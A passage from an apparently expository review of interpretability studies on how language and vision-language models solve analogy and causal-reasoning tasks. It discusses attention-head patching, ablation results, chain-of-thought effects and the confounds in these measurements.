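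The measure makes the two predictions look more opposed than they may be. Each gives a 1 to two of the six pairs and a 0 to the rest, and they never give a 1 to the same pair. The correlation between them is therefore negative before anyone looks at a model:

$$r = \frac{0 - \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{3} - \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

A layer that fits the object prediction perfectly must score −0.5 on the relational one, even if no second process competes with the first.

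### Two heads in Gemma-4-26B

The researchers then looked for the responsible heads in Gemma-4-26B, which has 30 layers. They used two prompts with the same images but swapped A and B. They patched each head's final-position output from the second prompt into the first and measured how much the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B" changed. If the relational match is A in the first prompt and B in the second, patching a head that supports the relation should move the model towards "B".

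Most heads had almost no effect, but two stood out. Head 12 in layer 28 supported the relational match, and patching it shifted the gap by about one logit. Head 11 in layer 12 supported the object match, since patching it had the opposite effect. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that two circuits compete, an earlier one for objects and a later one for relations. They use "circuit" loosely, since they didn't trace how the heads connect. The larger Gemma-4-31B had a similar arrangement, and patching a relational head in layer 58 of 60 shifted the gap by 11.7 logits. In five other models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

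However, swapping the images changes the answer letter along with the position of the relational match. A head that only carried "the answer is A" would therefore look like a relational head, and we would expect to find such a head near the end of the model. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem with ABA patterns by changing the rule while keeping the answer the same. The same could be done with images:

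| | Both samples | Image A | Image B | Relational match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | ABA | ABA | ABB | A |
| Second prompt | ABB | ABB | ABA | A |

If a head carries the samples' pattern, patching it from the second prompt into the first should move the model towards "B", the image with the ABB pattern, whereas patching a head that carries only the letter should change nothing.

Another possibility is that the object head just opposes whatever answer the rest of the model favours. Gemma-4-26B almost always favours the relational match, so such a head would seem to support the object match even if it carried no information about objects.

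### Removing the relational heads

Minegishi and colleagues also removed the relational heads from Gemma-4-26B by setting their outputs to zero. They used 30 of the hardest problems, each in both orders. The table shows how often the model chose the relational match:

| Heads removed | Direct answer | After reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100.0% |
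| The three strongest | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Removing three heads is thus enough to destroy the model's preference when it answers directly. But if an object circuit competes with the relational one, removing the relational heads should let the object circuit determine the answer and push the score well below 50%. Instead the score fell to exactly 50%, which is also what a model would get if it always named the same letter. The result fits the explanation that these heads carry the final choice to the output at least as well as the explanation that they represent the relation. Researchers could check by asking the model without these heads an unrelated question, such as which image contains a circle. If it failed that too, the heads would have a more general function.

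A test on ARC-AGI-1 suggests that the heads do matter for other problems. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the model must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Even when intact, Gemma-4-26B completely solved only about 23% of the puzzles, so the researchers measured the share of cells it got right. Removing the three relational heads lowered that share more than removing three random heads did. The same was true of Gemma-4-31B.

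The random heads came from all over the network, while most of the relational heads were near the end, where heads may be important for any kind of output. A grid of the wrong size counted as entirely wrong, so damage to the format could look like damage to the reasoning. Removing other heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

### Why reasoning in words restores the answer

With the three heads removed, Gemma-4-26B still chose the relational match in all 60 cases when it reasoned in words first (chain-of-thought). Minegishi and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but the difference between answering with and without this reasoning suggests one.

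To answer directly, the model must compare the images and bring the result to the last token in one pass through its layers. When the model writes first, it can describe the images one at a time. Its description of each sample might contain the words "small, large, small", which stay in the context, where later tokens can attend to them. The model then has to compare short pieces of text instead of images, and other heads may be able to do this. Once the model has written that image A has the same pattern, producing the final letter requires little more than copying. Claude Opus 4.6 follows this order in its traces, first stating what the samples have in common and then considering the two candidates.

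The heads were presumably missing throughout the written reasoning, not just at the final letter. If so, the model can recognise the pattern and compare the images without them, and needs them only to answer immediately. But written reasoning didn't help Qwen3.5-0.8B, perhaps because the model couldn't describe the images well enough, and it slightly lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score, from 89.3% to 85.3%.

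Circuits that researchers find on single-step answers may not explain how a model solves an analogy when it reasons in writing first. An ablation can show that a model needs certain heads to output "cloud" immediately after the last caret, but not that it would need them if it first wrote "the first and third words match". Most of the evidence on analogies comes from immediate answers, while many current models reason at length before they answer. To find out whether these models use the same heads, researchers would have to patch heads at the point where the model first states the relation, since by the final answer it may only be copying its own conclusion.

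### Heads that follow the content

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) also compared heads for relations with heads for content, although it tested everyday causal reasoning rather than analogy. The researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible answers. In one, stew is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants must say whether the stew gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but fewer than 1% of people chose that answer. When the scenario mentioned coffee instead of stew, 79% of people chose "colder".

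Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma-4-12B, whose answers most resembled people's, scored 61%. People and models tended to fail on the same questions. Most people can explain that a stove heats only what is on it, yet they sometimes choose the answer that matches on the surface. Such a choice is therefore weak evidence that a system can't represent the underlying structure.

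Studdiford and Lupyan then sorted the models' attention heads by how they responded to two kinds of change. If a scenario has a painting north of Ali, for example, moving the painting south of him changes the right answer, but replacing it with a mountain doesn't. They patched each head's output from the changed scenarios into the original and called the head abstraction-sensitive if the first kind of change affected the model's answer more, or content-sensitive if the second did. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, which resembles the order of objects and relations in the vision-language models.

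When Studdiford and Lupyan removed the content-sensitive heads from Gemma-4-12B, its answers quickly became less like people's. Removing the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. Across 15 models, removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the preference for right answers more than removing the abstraction-sensitive heads did. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models respond like people because the models match patterns in the content, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

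Part of this result follows from what the researchers measured. People's answers change when stew replaces coffee, and a head that ignored the difference couldn't reproduce that change. The sorting is also imperfect, because changing north to south changes the right answer too, so a head that carried only the answer word would count as abstraction-sensitive. To cover more models, the researchers estimated a head's effect from its direct contribution to the logits. This misses heads that work through later heads, as the symbol abstraction heads do in ABA patterns. Content and relation may not separate cleanly into different heads, since even the symbol abstraction heads' outputs contain traces of the words.

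### Absent or overridden?

Qwen3.5-0.8B is the model most likely to lack a relational mechanism. Its layers never grouped the images by pattern, and reasoning in words didn't help. Its layers did group the images by object, but it didn't prefer the object match either, so it may have been unable to do the task.

InternVL3-8B is a better candidate for a mechanism that surface similarity overrides. It chose the object match 71% of the time, yet patching revealed a head that supported the relational match by 0.44 logits. A head that only carried the final letter would mostly have supported the object match, since the model usually picks it. The finding is tentative because this was the strongest of many heads tested on only 30 problems, so its score may be partly luck.

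Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 42.5% to 99.9% after reasoning in words, but this doesn't show that it had already detected the relation when answering directly. Gemma-4-26B could reach the relation in words without the heads it needed for a direct answer, so Haiku may have no effective mechanism for answering directly. Reasoning may also change how a model interprets the question. If a model reads "XXX" as a name for certain objects, the object match is a sensible choice.

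Varying the number of objects per image avoids both problems because the model answers directly each time. GPT-5.4-mini chose the relational match about 23% of the time with three objects and 67% with twenty. A model that couldn't detect the relation at all shouldn't improve this much, unless the general appearance of an image with many objects reveals the pattern.

Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by keeping the samples and image A but filling image B with new objects in the wrong pattern, so that neither option contained anything familiar. If InternVL3-8B then chose image A, it must have been able to detect the relation, and the familiar objects had overridden it in the original task. If it chose at random, it probably lacked a usable mechanism for direct answers. Removing the heads that support the object match should also make the model switch to the relational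 match, but only if it has a relational signal.

Lewis and Mitchell's symbol alphabets come close to this kind of test for the older GPT models. Symbols have no familiar order, so the ordinary alphabet can't suggest a competing answer. If interference from it were the main problem, the models should have done better with symbols than with scrambled letters, but they did worse. The comparison is inexact because the simplest symbol problems covered only two of the six types of transformation, and a model could still copy the last symbol of the example. Even so, it suggests that these models couldn't reliably apply the relation in an unfamiliar order, and that interference from the ordinary alphabet was not the main cause of their errors.
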